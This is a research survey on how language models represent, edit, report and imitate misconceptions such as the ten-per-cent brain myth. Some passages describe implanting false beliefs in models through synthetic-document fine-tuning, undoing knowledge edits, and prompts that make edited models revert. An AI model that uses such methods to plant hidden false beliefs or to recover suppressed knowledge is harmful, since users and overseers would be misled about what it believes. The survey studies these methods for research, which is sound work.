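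Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran that later test in *PRISM Edit* and also looked for the cause. They compared the model's hidden states for the same subject in prompts with old and new dates. In the layers that editing methods change, the two states had a cosine similarity of at least 0.97, where 1 means that they point the same way. The date affected the answer only in later layers. Huang and colleagues conclude that a single edit in the earlier layers can't store different answers for different dates. That may be slightly too strong. If the keys are as similar as the hidden states, an edit could change the answer for one date without changing it for the other, but by the same geometry as for penalties, the edit would have to be about four times as large.

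Their own method lets the later layers determine which answer the model gives. It searches for one value that produces the new answer with a new date, the old answer with an old date, and the new answer with no date. On 1,000 real changes, the edited model gave both the current and the former answer correctly in 37.4 per cent of cases. With AlphaEdit, the figure was 19.4 per cent, even though the researchers had added the old fact as a second edit.

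A misconception poses the same retrieval problem as a former fact, because the model should give the old answer in one context and the new answer everywhere else. But a former president's name is still the correct answer for an earlier date, while "ten per cent" was never correct, so the model can only attribute it to someone. Unlike a former fact, a misconception also needs refuting. Yin and colleagues argue for keeping the old answer only when the fact has changed over time. They put errors in a separate category, for correction, and don't consider whether a model should retain them.

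The *PRISM Edit* method could be adapted by replacing the dates with attributions, so that the model completes "A common myth is that people use..." with "ten per cent" but answers "virtually all" when asked directly how much of the brain people use. Huang and colleagues expect the mechanism to extend beyond time, but they tested only dates.

### What remains under an edit

A common objection to editing is that it overrides an answer without replacing the knowledge behind it. This would help a model that has to discuss the old claim, as long as the model could still access the remaining knowledge.

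Good evidence suggests that much of the old knowledge survives. In *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) split a weight matrix edited with ROME into simple components and removed the largest few, without using the original weights or any information about the edit. At best, this restored the original answer in 94 per cent of cases in GPT-2 XL, 80 per cent in Llama 3 and about 63 per cent in Qwen2.5. This probably works because ROME adds a matrix to the old weights without deleting anything.

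In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found that a single set of deletions could undo many different edits. They trained it on 3,000 edits and tested it on others, where the model went back to favouring the original answer in 68 to 82 per cent of cases after ROME and 70 to 78 per cent after MEMIT. In GPT-2 XL, ROME had made the edited layer's signal for the new answer about 35 times as strong as normal. Attention in later layers then gave this signal too much weight, while the MLPs in those layers behaved much as before. Holmov and colleagues conclude that these edits suppress the old fact rather than erase it. They did not test AlphaEdit.

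They also think this explains why edits fail to spread to related facts, but the errors that Cohen and colleagues recorded only partly fit that explanation. In a sample of failures after ROME edits, the models gave their original answer only 20.5 to 27 per cent of the time. Otherwise, they gave a response like "unknown" or made a new mistake. If the edits only covered up intact knowledge, the models should have given the original answer more often. ROME seems to override the target fact and also disturb related ones.

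A prompt can sometimes bring back the old answer without changing the weights. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, edited Llama 3, then mentioned the old answer before asking about the new one, for example with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" After an edit with AlphaEdit, the model reverted to the old answer in 72.5 per cent of cases when the prompt began with an encyclopedia summary of the old answer, and in 34.5 per cent when it began with a question like the one about Biden. The researchers built the test from cases that had already shown the problem, so these aren't rates for ordinary edits.

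This matters for misconceptions because it's hard to ask about a myth without mentioning it. "Why do people think we use ten per cent of our brains?" contains the old answer, so it might prompt an edited model to assert the myth again. The model would then still have the information it needs to discuss the myth, but the correction would fail when someone asked about it.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*, found that edited models sometimes changed their answer partway through a reply. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome would say "Rome", then deny it and go back to Paris. On direct questions, Llama 3.1 did this 4.1 to 29.3 per cent of the time, depending on the editing method. When the researchers made an unedited Qwen model begin its reply with the false answer, it contradicted itself 95.6 per cent of the time.

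They present this as a basic flaw in overwriting facts, but a model that denies that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome is right, and a true correction might meet much less resistance. Their remedy is more relevant to myths. They added a story about how the fact had changed, such as a diplomatic agreement to move the tower. By connecting the old answer to the new one, the story cut the Qwen model's rate to 6.6 per cent. For the brain myth, the equivalent would be an account of why people believed it and what the evidence shows. A model can't learn that account without also learning the myth.

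### Implanting a belief with documents

Developers can also change a fact by writing many documents in which the new version is true and fine-tuning the model on them. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with AlphaEdit and with telling the model the new fact in its prompt. The researchers implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from plausible news to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents, such as textbooks and news articles, and the researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.

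The researchers judged how deeply the model had absorbed a claim by checking whether it used the claim in related tasks, kept to it under pressure and represented it internally as true. One claim was that cakes bake at 450°F, rather than the usual 350°F. They tested whether the model used this claim by having it write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. They applied pressure by telling the model that its training had included something false, or by having another model argue with it for four turns.

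Training on the documents worked best overall, producing models that used most of the claims in related tasks and usually defended them in argument. Models given the claim only in a prompt also used it, but often dropped it when challenged. AlphaEdit did badly throughout, often changing one aspect of a claim without the rest. The comparison isn't quite even, because AlphaEdit works on single-sentence facts, so the researchers had to break each detailed story into sentences for it.

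The evidence on whether the trained models still represented the implanted claims as false depends on the probe used. An ordinary truth probe labelled most of the claims true and the original facts false, except for the most blatant falsehoods. But it gave similar results for claims made only in the prompt, which the models soon abandoned, so this is weak evidence of a lasting change. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller Llama model to separate implanted falsehoods from truths. These identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the invented events from after the model's training data ended and three of the five from before. Even a successful probe may have been detecting something else, such as the synthetic documents' frequent use of words for surprise.

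Training on documents may also produce a more durable change than editing does. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) found that edited facts survive later training less well than facts from pretraining, perhaps because an edit sits in one layer. *Learning and Unlearning of Fabricated Knowledge in Language Models* (Sun, Miller and colleagues, 2024) found that facts contradicting common knowledge lasted for tens of thousands of training steps after they appeared in the training data, although a special kind of update could largely erase them.

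*Believe It or Not* includes a test in which a model had to find what was false in a text that stated the implanted claim. Models trained on documents mostly failed, except with the least plausible claims. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, yet called it false when asked to criticise a text about it. Slocum and colleagues did not run the matching test for a correction, which would show the model a text that states the old myth and ask what is wrong with it.

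In the arguments, the models came closer to discussing the replaced claim. When the other model defended the original fact, the trained models often argued back with details from their documents. The researchers graded only which side a model took, so the quality of these rebuttals is unknown. In one example, a Qwen model trained on the cake claim considered both temperatures, acknowledged that 350°F is common advice, and still chose 450°F. It could report the replaced answer without switching back to it, at least for a baking temperature that appears in many recipes.

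## Do models trained to be truthful still report, explain and imitate false beliefs?

Most models people use have never had a specific myth removed by unlearning or editing. Their developers have trained them to be accurate and safe in general, which should make them say that people use virtually all of their brains. But a user may instead want a record of what a patient believes, or a simulated pupil who gets the biology wrong for teaching practice. Ordinary models often give the fact anyway, though it is less clear whether training for truthfulness is the cause.

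### How TruthfulQA scores an answer

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a misconception, such as what percentage of the brain a human typically uses. An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "I have no comment" to every question would get the full truth score of 1 on each, even if it could have answered correctly.

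Graders therefore also score informativeness, how much an answer reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. "I have no comment" scores 0.1 for informativeness if the question has an answer. A hesitant reply that the figure is probably around 10 per cent scores 0.7 for informativeness but only 0.2 for truth.

The original results are old, but they show why the second score matters. With an ordinary prompt, 20.4 per cent of GPT-3's answers were true. With a prompt that included a warning about common myths and an instruction to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, 58.1 per cent were true. But the share of answers that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2 to 21.4 per cent. Nearly all of the improvement came from answers that avoided falsehoods by saying very little. A harsh penalty for wrong answers can similarly teach a model to abstain.

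Even together, the two scores don't measure whether a model can discuss false beliefs. The questions are about the world, not what people believe about it, so a model could get perfect scores without being able to say who believes the brain myth or why. If a model wrote a play in which a motivational speaker repeated the myth, the line would count as false, because the benchmark requires literal truth about the real world.

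An automated grader can also mistake discussion for assertion. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 to label answers true or false, and it agreed with human graders 90 to 96 per cent of the time on answers from the main families of models. But it wrongly rejected a person's answer that the ugly duckling becomes a swan in the "fictional Hans Christian Andersen tale", and another that gave the Loch Ness Monster, followed by "I'm kidding" and the correct animal. The grader had particular trouble with qualified answers and with answers that mixed true and false statements. Rewarding a model with such a grader might therefore penalise good rebuttals, because they restate the myth.

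### Acknowledging what a user believes

In Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025), James Zou, a data scientist at the university, uses the brain myth to illustrate a different test. He describes telling ChatGPT that he believes people use only 10 per cent of their brains, then asking what fraction he believes they use. The correct answer is 10 per cent, but the model asks for clarification and explains that the idea is a myth.

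The explanation is accurate and would be welcome in many conversations, but it doesn't answer the question, which was about Zou's belief. A doctor taking a patient's history needs to record that the patient thinks a treatment is dangerous, whether or not it is. A teacher has to know what a pupil believes before correcting it. Saying "You told me ten per cent, though people actually use virtually all of their brains" reports Zou's belief and corrects it, without asserting the myth.

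Zou's example comes from work on KaBLE, a benchmark that Suzgun, Gur and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Belief in the Machine*. It has 13,000 questions in 13 tasks. In one task, the model reads "I believe that X" and must answer "Do I believe that X?" with yes, no or undeterminable. The right answer is always yes. In other tasks, the belief belongs to someone else, such as Mary, or the question is whether the statement itself is true.

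The researchers first tested 15 models and later 24, publishing the larger study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025. The figures below come from Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025). "Newer" models are those released from May 2024 onwards, starting with GPT-4o, so even these are now old.

| Measure | Older models | Newer models |
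|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in judging true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in judging false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when the user's belief is false instead of true | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop when a third person's belief is false instead of true | 15.5% | 1.6% |

*Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth and belief* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the newer models acknowledged 95 per cent of false beliefs held by a third person but only 62.6 per cent of those held by the user. The lower rate matters because users who hold a misconception are the ones who most need a reply that starts from what they believe.

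### When fact-checking replaces the question

To look for the cause, Nguyen and Salim (2026) tested ten open models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 families in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*. They used KaBLE's 500 true and 500 false statements but varied the verb phrase. The models were less accurate when the statement was false, by 28 percentage points with "I believe", 49 with "I am certain" and 50 with "I vaguely remember".

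Some of that last gap may not be error. "Remember" usually implies that the thing remembered is true, so a model could reasonably deny that anyone remembers a false statement. That reasoning doesn't apply to "believe" or "am certain", since people can believe or be certain of something false.

The pattern reversed with "I seriously doubt", and models did worse on true statements, often denying that the user doubted them. We would expect this if the models were judging whether the statement was true and then attributing to the user whichever belief matched the facts.

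Another model sorted 9,000 samples of the models' written reasoning and classed 42.9 per cent as explicitly checking whether the statement was true. On false statements, the models answered correctly in 25.1 per cent of the samples with such a check and 75.8 per cent of those without one. Harder questions might have caused both the checking and the errors, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. The table averages the results for "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain".

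| Added instruction | False beliefs acknowledged | True beliefs acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 86.2% |
| Check the facts first | 37.2% | 84.4% |
| You may or may not check the facts | 56.8% | 87.1% |
| Your job is not to check the facts | 80.7% | 94.5% |

All three instructions also reminded the model that the question was about the user's stated belief. The reminder alone can't explain the improvement, because accuracy fell when the reminder came with an instruction to check the facts. The models could acknowledge false beliefs, but their tendency to fact-check interfered.

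The researchers could partly separate acknowledging false beliefs from judging false claims in one model, Llama 3.1 8B. They weakened its attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, from the answer back to the claim. The model then acknowledged 71 per cent of false beliefs, up from 59, while its accuracy at judging false claims fell only from 83 to 80 per cent. The same change did little for eight of the other models and made the smallest one worse.

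Telling a model not to check facts is a poor general fix because it could also stop the model from correcting a user who needs correcting. The instruction is more useful for diagnosing the problem.

### Mistaking a rebuttal for the myth

A model that moderates posts or grades pupils' work must similarly distinguish people who spread a falsehood from people who refute it. Gligorić and colleagues measured how often models of 2023 and early 2024 got this wrong, using the pairs of misleading posts and replies described earlier. GPT-4 labelled 10.2 per cent of the refutations as misinformation, and the two versions of GPT-3.5 labelled 22.1 and 26.1 per cent of them as misinformation.

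When asked directly whether a text used misleading language or only mentioned it, GPT-4 misclassified 23.4 per cent of the refutations as using it. Across misinformation and hate speech, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 15.8 per cent of the replies it had misclassified, compared with 4.5 per cent of the others.

Models were also more likely to flag refutations that contained terms such as "vaccine" and "mRNA", and less likely to flag those that called something "fake" or "lies", so a calm correction was more likely to be flagged than an angry one. Quotation marks ought to make a mention easier to spot, but they didn't help. GPT-4 flagged 25 per cent of the refutations that had them and 10 per cent of those that didn't. The researchers suggest this is because people tend to use quotation marks for the worst language.

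Better prompts removed much of the error. One prompt defined the distinction between using and mentioning language, gave worked examples and told GPT-4 to reason step by step about which applied. Its error rate on refutations of misinformation fell from 10.2 to 4.2 per cent, while the share of real misinformation it caught fell only from 92.0 to 89.6 per cent. For hate speech, the error rate fell from 8.9 to 1.6 per cent. As with users' beliefs, the model had much of the ability but didn't reliably apply it.

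These models are several generations old, and their error rates don't indicate how often current models err. The more recent puzzle about Robin, who read a sentence aloud in class, suggests that newer models notice when someone is reciting a claim, but it didn't test moderation.

### Safety instructions and weak arguments

Rebutting a falsehood takes more than recognising it. In *Is Safer Better?*, Bonaldi, Damo and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety measures weaken a model's arguments, though the arguments were against hate speech rather than false claims as such. They chose an early version of Mistral's seven-billion-parameter model because, as far as they knew, it had received no safety training. For half of the replies, they added a standard safety instruction telling the model to avoid harmful or negative content and promote "fairness and positivity".

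Seventeen volunteers rated 285 pairs of hateful messages and replies. They scored the replies from 1 to 5 for cogency, meaning the amount and soundness of the supporting argument. Replies written without the safety instruction averaged 3.38, and those written with it averaged 3.04. Ratings for politeness and suitability hardly differed, and the two sets scored almost equally on an automated safety check.

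One example shows where the difference came from. Given a racist claim that some peoples can't be civilised, the model with the safety instruction called it harmful and appealed for "a more just and equitable society". Without the instruction, the model said the claim had no scientific support and explained what civilisation does depend on. The first reply condemns the claim but gives someone who half believes it little reason to change their mind.

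Since both sets of replies came from the same weights, the safety instruction can't have erased anything. Its effect was also smaller when the prompt told the model which part of the message to answer. The instruction lowered cogency from 3.53 to 2.78 without that direction, but only from 3.48 to 3.27 when the prompt pointed to the stereotype behind the message. A developer may be able to get a substantive rebuttal by asking for it more precisely.

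### Playing a student who is wrong

Teachers can practise on a simulated student only if the model keeps making the mistakes a real student would make. *Can LLMs Simulate Novice Programmers' Misconceptions?* (Yeltekin, 2026) tested whether models can do this, using 30 false beliefs that beginners hold about Python.

In one question, a program checks that a list has something in it and that its first item is 1. The list is empty, so Python stops after the first check and the program prints "safe". A beginner who thinks that Python always carries out both checks would expect an error, because an empty list has no first item. Yeltekin described the misconception to each model and told it to answer as someone who held it. These are some of the results on 60 questions:

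| Model | Gave the misconception's answer | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.0% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion parameters | 86.7% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3-coder, 30 billion | 45.0% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 61.7% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5-coder, 14 billion | 55.0% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 38.3% | 55.0% |
| Qwen2.5-coder, 7 billion | 53.4% | 33.3% |

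The strongest models rarely reverted to the right answer. They were also good at the reverse task, inferring the misconception from a wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol described the misconception correctly in 91.7 per cent of cases and picked it from a list of all 30 in 98.3 per cent. Another strong model, Claude Fable 5, had written the questions, including the plausible wrong answers, and only four of the 60 needed revision. So a model can be very accurate about Python and still explain false beliefs about it, imitate them and invent material based on them.

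The test is fairly easy, though. Half of the questions were true-or-false, where any wrong answer counted as the misconception's answer, and the model had to stay in character for only one reply.

Staying in character after a correction is much harder. Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, had seven models play students who had made a mistake in maths. For instance, a student might work out 182 − 125 by taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column, which gives 63 instead of 57. A simulated teacher then responded in one of three ways:

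- **Targeted:** it addressed the student's actual misconception.
- **Misaligned:** it addressed a different misconception about the same kind of maths.
- **Generic:** it said only that the answer was wrong.

A believable student would usually reach 57 after the first response and stay wrong or confused after the others. The researchers measured this with a selective flip score:

score = T − ½(M + G)

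T, M and G are the shares of students who switch to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback. A student who responds only to relevant help would score 1, and one who switches whatever the feedback would score 0. The table shows results for four of the models on a set of arithmetic problems.

| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 68% | 59% | 0.09 |
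| Llama 3.3 70B | 91% | 89% | 73% | 0.10 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96% | 94% | 93% | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-80B-Thinking | 96% | 95% | 95% | 0.01 |

The better a model was at finding the right answer without help, the worse it was at playing the student. The models usually engaged with the feedback and gave plausible reasoning rather than simply agreeing, but they reached the correct answer even when the feedback was irrelevant. In one case, Qwen3-80B-Thinking received advice about the wrong misconception, solved the problem again from its own knowledge, and corrected itself using a fact about absolute values that appeared only in the advice it had not been given.

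The prompt gave these models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they had to guess what the student they were playing believed. That may explain part of the contrast with Yeltekin's results, but not all of it. In another version, the models first had to justify the wrong answer, and several of the stronger ones wrote reasoning that fitted the misconception well, then dropped it as soon as the teacher objected. A model playing a motivational speaker might likewise claim convincingly that people leave ninety per cent of their brains unused, then correct the claim when someone in the audience challenges it.

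Do and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on several thousand invented exchanges in which the student changed their mind only in response to relevant feedback. This raised Qwen3-4B's score on the arithmetic problems by 0.56 and Llama 3.1 8B's by 0.45. The gains were 0.25 and 0.09 on a set of real multiple-choice questions with finer distinctions between misconceptions. Much of the improvement carried over from one set of problems to the other.

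Other work on simulated students also favours fine-tuning. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) describes it as the typical way to predict students' errors reliably, and *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) cites evidence that it makes simulated students considerably more faithful than prompting does. But *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models* (2026) points to the "Student Data Paradox", an earlier finding that models trained on students' dialogue got worse at facts and reasoning. A developer who teaches a model to imitate the brain myth would have to check that the model hadn't also begun to assert the myth.

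### Is truthfulness training to blame?

These failures look like side effects of training for truth, but they could have other causes. A model might be poor at representing what other people think, refuse out of caution, or misunderstand the task.

There is some evidence for the first. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) tested 41 open models and found them less sensitive than people to what a character in a story knows. A high score on such a test can also mislead. In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, GPT-4 got a perfect score for judging that people who made tactless remarks probably didn't know the relevant facts. But "didn't know" was always the right answer, so the researchers wrote new stories to rule out a bias towards that answer.

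Still, weak understanding of other minds is a poor explanation for the KaBLE results, because a model that acknowledges Mary's false belief 95 per cent of the time can represent a false belief. Repeating what a user said one sentence earlier also shouldn't require much insight.

Refusal doesn't explain those results well either. Only 2.1 per cent of the reasoning samples that Nguyen and Salim examined treated the belief as too subjective to determine, the category closest to declining to answer. Caution may matter more in content moderation. Gligorić and colleagues suspect that safety features against health disinformation make models sensitive to words like "vaccine", but they didn't test this.

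Misunderstanding the task explains more of the failures. Adding one sentence of instruction recovered most of the missing acknowledgements, and a better prompt more than halved GPT-4's errors on refutations. Prompting helped less with imitation. When Do and colleagues told their simulated students to consider whether the feedback was relevant to their reasoning, the scores barely changed.

But why do models misread these tasks as requests for the truth? In their first paper, Suzgun and colleagues suspected the examples used to train models to follow instructions. Such training may well reward correcting falsehoods far more often than it rewards repeating back a user's mistaken belief. This is plausible, and the comparisons that bear on it give mixed results:

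- **Older and newer models on KaBLE.** The newer models were much better at recognising false statements, by 20 points. If accuracy came at the expense of acknowledging beliefs, the gap for users' false beliefs should have widened, yet it narrowed slightly.
- **Two versions of GPT-3.5.** Gligorić and colleagues compared the chat version with one they describe as having had no reinforcement learning from human feedback. The chat version flagged fewer refutations as misinformation and also missed less of the real thing.
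- **Coding models and their general counterparts.** Yeltekin attributes the failures of the coding models to heavy training on correct code. Qwen3-coder's reasoning began by assuming the misconception and then switched midway to solving the problem. The difference was large at 30 billion parameters but small at 14 billion, and it went the other way at 7 billion.
- **Models with similar training.** Nguyen and Salim's ten models had all been trained to follow instructions, yet with "I believe", Gemma 3 27B acknowledged 97 per cent of false beliefs and Qwen 3.5 35B only 33 per cent. Within the Qwen 3.5 family, the 27-billion-parameter model managed 85 per cent.

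None of these comparisons isolates truthfulness training. Newer models differ from older ones in size, data and much else, and coding models usually differ from their counterparts in more than the amount of correct code they were trained on. Bonaldi and colleagues had the cleanest comparison, but they varied an instruction, not the training. They could have made a better one using the next version of the Mistral model, which they suspected had received safety training. It gave unsafe replies to 17.7 per cent of their test prompts, down from 56.6 per cent for the earlier version, but they used only the earlier version to write arguments.

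A direct test would train two copies of the same model, one with rewards for true answers to questions about misconceptions and the other with an equal amount of training on unrelated questions. Researchers would ask both copies to acknowledge a user's false belief, summarise the case for it, rebut it and answer an objection as a believer would. They would also repeat each request with an explicit instruction not to correct the claim, to see whether any loss was only a change in default behaviour. A first attempt using the saved copies of OLMo-3 would take less work, although those copies differ in more than truthfulness training.

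## Can a model learn to understand false claims without learning to make them?

Developers can also intervene earlier, during pretraining. They could delete every page that says people use only ten per cent of their brains, so that the model never learns to repeat the claim. Or they could keep those pages and change how the model learns from them, hoping it will recognise the claim without tending to make it. Researchers have tried several versions of both approaches, though mostly on toxic or hazardous text.

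### What filtering takes away

Filtering toxic text out of a model's training data can make its output less toxic but also make it worse at identifying toxicity. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found this with models of 1.5 billion parameters, which they trained from scratch on web text. They scored each document for toxicity and removed those above a threshold, which at its strictest left 61 per cent of the text. Models trained on the most heavily filtered text produced the least toxic output but were the worst at identifying toxic posts, even after training on labelled examples of that task. A shortage of text can't be the whole explanation, because the model that identified toxicity best was also trained on less text, with the least toxic 8 per cent removed.

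If misconceptions work the same way, a filter that removed every mention of the brain myth would make the myth harder for a model to recognise. It would be better to remove only the pages that assert the myth, but the filter would then have to distinguish them from pages that debunk it.

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, built a classifier to make this distinction. It sorts web pages into safe, topical and toxic, where a topical page discusses something harmful without promoting it. One of their examples is a BBC article on why some people believe the Earth is flat. Most of the pages the classifier wrongly called toxic merely reported harmful statements or events. It also did poorly on the category that includes misinformation and conspiracy theories, where 36 per cent of the pages it flagged as toxic were not labelled toxic, and it missed 43 per cent of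 the pages that were. A filter like this would delete some debunkings of the brain myth and keep many pages that assert it.

A model can still use information filtered out of its training data if someone supplies it. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on text from which they had removed documents about hazardous biology. They tested the models on 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. Without the abstracts, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the relevant abstract in the prompt, they scored close to a model trained on unfiltered text, although EleutherAI's blog post about the same models, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, reports a small remaining gap.

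Circuit breaking, a safeguard that scrambles a model's hidden states for hazardous text, did stop the filtered models from using the abstracts. RMU, a similar method, also stopped models from using facts about invented authors. So if a user brings up the brain myth, a model that has never seen it should be able to restate it, and may do so better than a model that has unlearned it. But the user would also have to supply the myth's history and the reasons for its appeal.

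Filtering out hazardous biology worked well, but filtering out toxic text has had mixed results. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can keep a model from learning precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, whereas a model can pick up a general tendency such as rudeness anywhere, because it requires no precise knowledge. A famous misconception fits neither description well, because the figure of ten per cent is precise but appears in so many documents that a filter would probably miss some. Going along with whatever false claim a user makes is more like a general tendency, and filtering out one myth would hardly change it.

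### Showing the text without rewarding it

Wang and colleagues proposed a way to keep risky text in the training data without teaching a model to produce it. Their method is called SLUNG, short for Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate. A classifier first labels each token as risky or safe, and the training loss treats the two groups differently:

loss = −(sum of log p over the safe tokens) − (sum of f over the risky tokens)

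Here p is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it, including the risky ones. In the masked version of SLUNG, f is zero, so training neither rewards nor penalises the model for predicting risky tokens. In the unlikelihood version, f is log(1 − p), the same penalty that Welleck and colleagues used against repetition.

Suppose a document reads "People use only ten per cent of their brains. Scientists call this a myth", and a classifier labels the first sentence risky. If the model gives "ten per cent" a probability of 0.6 and "myth" a probability of 0.2, counting each as one token, the losses are:

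| Training | Loss at "ten per cent" | Loss at "myth" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.51 | 1.61 |
| Masked SLUNG | 0 | 1.61 |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 0.92 | 1.61 |

The model learns about the first sentence from the loss at "myth". When it predicts that word, its attention uses the hidden states at "ten per cent". The gradient flows back along the same path, so training adjusts those hidden states to make "myth" easier to predict. Elsewhere in the data, the model may see "People use virtually all of their brains. Scientists call this a fact." To predict both endings, the model needs hidden states that distinguish the false sentence from the true one, even though training never rewards it for producing the false one.

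This works only if the safe text that follows depends on the risky text in the right way. A motivational website might follow the myth with "Imagine what you could do with the rest!" A classifier that looks for false statements could easily label that sentence safe, and training would then teach the model to continue as if the myth were true. Toxic posts raise a similar problem, though insults often draw objections and myths on believers' websites usually don't.

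#### The toxicity test

Wang and colleagues took OLMo 1B, whose developers had filtered out most toxic text, and repeated the last four billion tokens of its pretraining with some documents replaced. About 5 per cent of the new mix came from Reddit posts that had failed the original toxicity filter. The masked version ignored the loss on sentences that were possibly or definitely toxic. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic sentences, because penalising the possibly toxic ones made the model slightly worse.

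To test recognition, the researchers trained linear probes on the models' last-layer hidden states to separate toxic comments from harmless ones. Models trained with either version of SLUNG did better than models trained ordinarily on the same posts, and they also produced less toxic text. Training on only the harmless sentences from those posts didn't improve recognition at all, so the gain seems to have come from seeing the toxic ones. SLUNG's advantages remained after the models were trained to follow instructions. However, a good probe score doesn't show that a model could explain why a comment is toxic.

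It isn't clear why SLUNG beat ordinary training at recognition. Under ordinary training, the hidden state at a toxic word also has to help predict the next toxic word. Masking removes that requirement, so the hidden state may be able to represent more of the information about the comment that helps predict later text.

The unlikelihood version predicted harmless Reddit posts slightly worse than the masked version, with a perplexity of 17.9 compared with 17.1. This is equivalent to the typical token probability falling from 5.8 to 5.6 per cent. Both models had seen the same toxic posts, so the penalty probably caused the difference. The original model, which had no extra Reddit training, scored 18.8. When Wang and colleagues varied the amount of toxic text in shorter runs, the masked version also made better use of larger amounts.

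Labelling mistakes also do less harm with masking. If a classifier mislabels a rebuttal of the brain myth as an assertion, masking wastes a useful example, whereas the unlikelihood loss trains the model not to write the rebuttal.

#### The name test

The second test used TOFU's invented authors. Wang and colleagues wanted the model to learn facts about these authors without learning to write their names, as a stand-in for learning from copyrighted text. They fine-tuned OLMo 1B on answers about the authors, labelling only the names as risky, and then asked it the corresponding questions.

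| Training | Answers containing an author's name | Fully correct | At least partly correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None on these authors | 57.5% | 3.5% | 15.5% |
| Ordinary | 34.3% | 28.2% | 51.4% |
| Masked SLUNG | 4.1% | 20.8% | 44.0% |
| Unlikelihood SLUNG | 1.5% | 22.3% | 43.6% |

The SLUNG models learned most of the facts but gave about a fifth to a quarter fewer fully correct answers than the ordinary model. When asked what Roshni Rahman was best known for, the masked model wrote, "She is best known for writing books in the genre of Chick Lit." It avoided names although training had never penalized them. One likely reason is that rewarding "She" at the start of some answers makes names less probable there.

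This success would be a problem if the suppressed text were a misconception. The untrained model named authors in more than half of its answers because it copied the names from the questions. SLUNG nearly eliminated this copying too, even where repeating the names would have been harmless. A model that avoided "ten per cent" to the same degree could still answer "No, that's a myth" when a user stated the claim, but it might be unable to restate the claim when asked for common brain myths.

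A developer could try to avoid this by labelling the myth's words as risky only where a page presents them as true, and training normally on reports and rebuttals. The model would then be rewarded as usual for writing "Many people believe that people use only ten per cent of their brains". This again requires a classifier that can tell an assertion from a report, and Mendu and colleagues' classifier was weak at this.

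#### The same masking can remove understanding

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used masking for the opposite purpose, to keep models from learning medical knowledge. They labelled medical tokens and ignored the loss on them during pretraining. In another version, called removal, they also replaced those tokens with a blank marker. Their largest models had 1.8 billion parameters.

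After this training, the models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, and many of their free-text answers were nonsense. One began, "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". Masking probably preserved understanding in one study and prevented it in the other because the two studies left different text unmasked. SLUNG masked toxic sentences and trained on the sentences around them, some of which depended on the toxic ones. Rathi and Radford masked whole stretches of medical text, so their models also weren't trained to predict the words that would have explained a symptom or treatment.

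The masked models may still have learned some medical information. Further training on medical text restored them to normal performance with about a quarter as much data as the models trained with blanks needed. But if a classifier masked every sentence about the brain myth, including those that explain what is wrong with it, the model would probably learn little about the myth.

Probes could distinguish medical tokens from other tokens in the filtered models, but were poor at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. The researchers suspect that the models could detect unfamiliar material without having learned much about it. That was enough to teach a model trained with blanks in place of medical text to refuse medical questions about twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary ones. Detecting unfamiliar material isn't enough to identify misconceptions,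 because a claim can be unfamiliar without being false.

### Labels, raw text and rewriting

SLUNG does not reward a model for predicting risky text. Other methods do, but they try to control when the model produces it.

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models to associate unwanted text with a label. In this method, called conditional training, a classifier scores every sentence, and software puts a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. The model then trains normally on the markers and the sentences together:

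loss = −log p(marker 1, sentence 1, marker 2, sentence 2, ...)

When people use the finished model, the software begins with the "good" marker. In models with 124 million parameters, this cut the average toxicity score of the output from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It balanced low toxicity and general ability better than filtering or the unlikelihood loss did. Putting a marker before each sentence worked much better than labelling whole documents.

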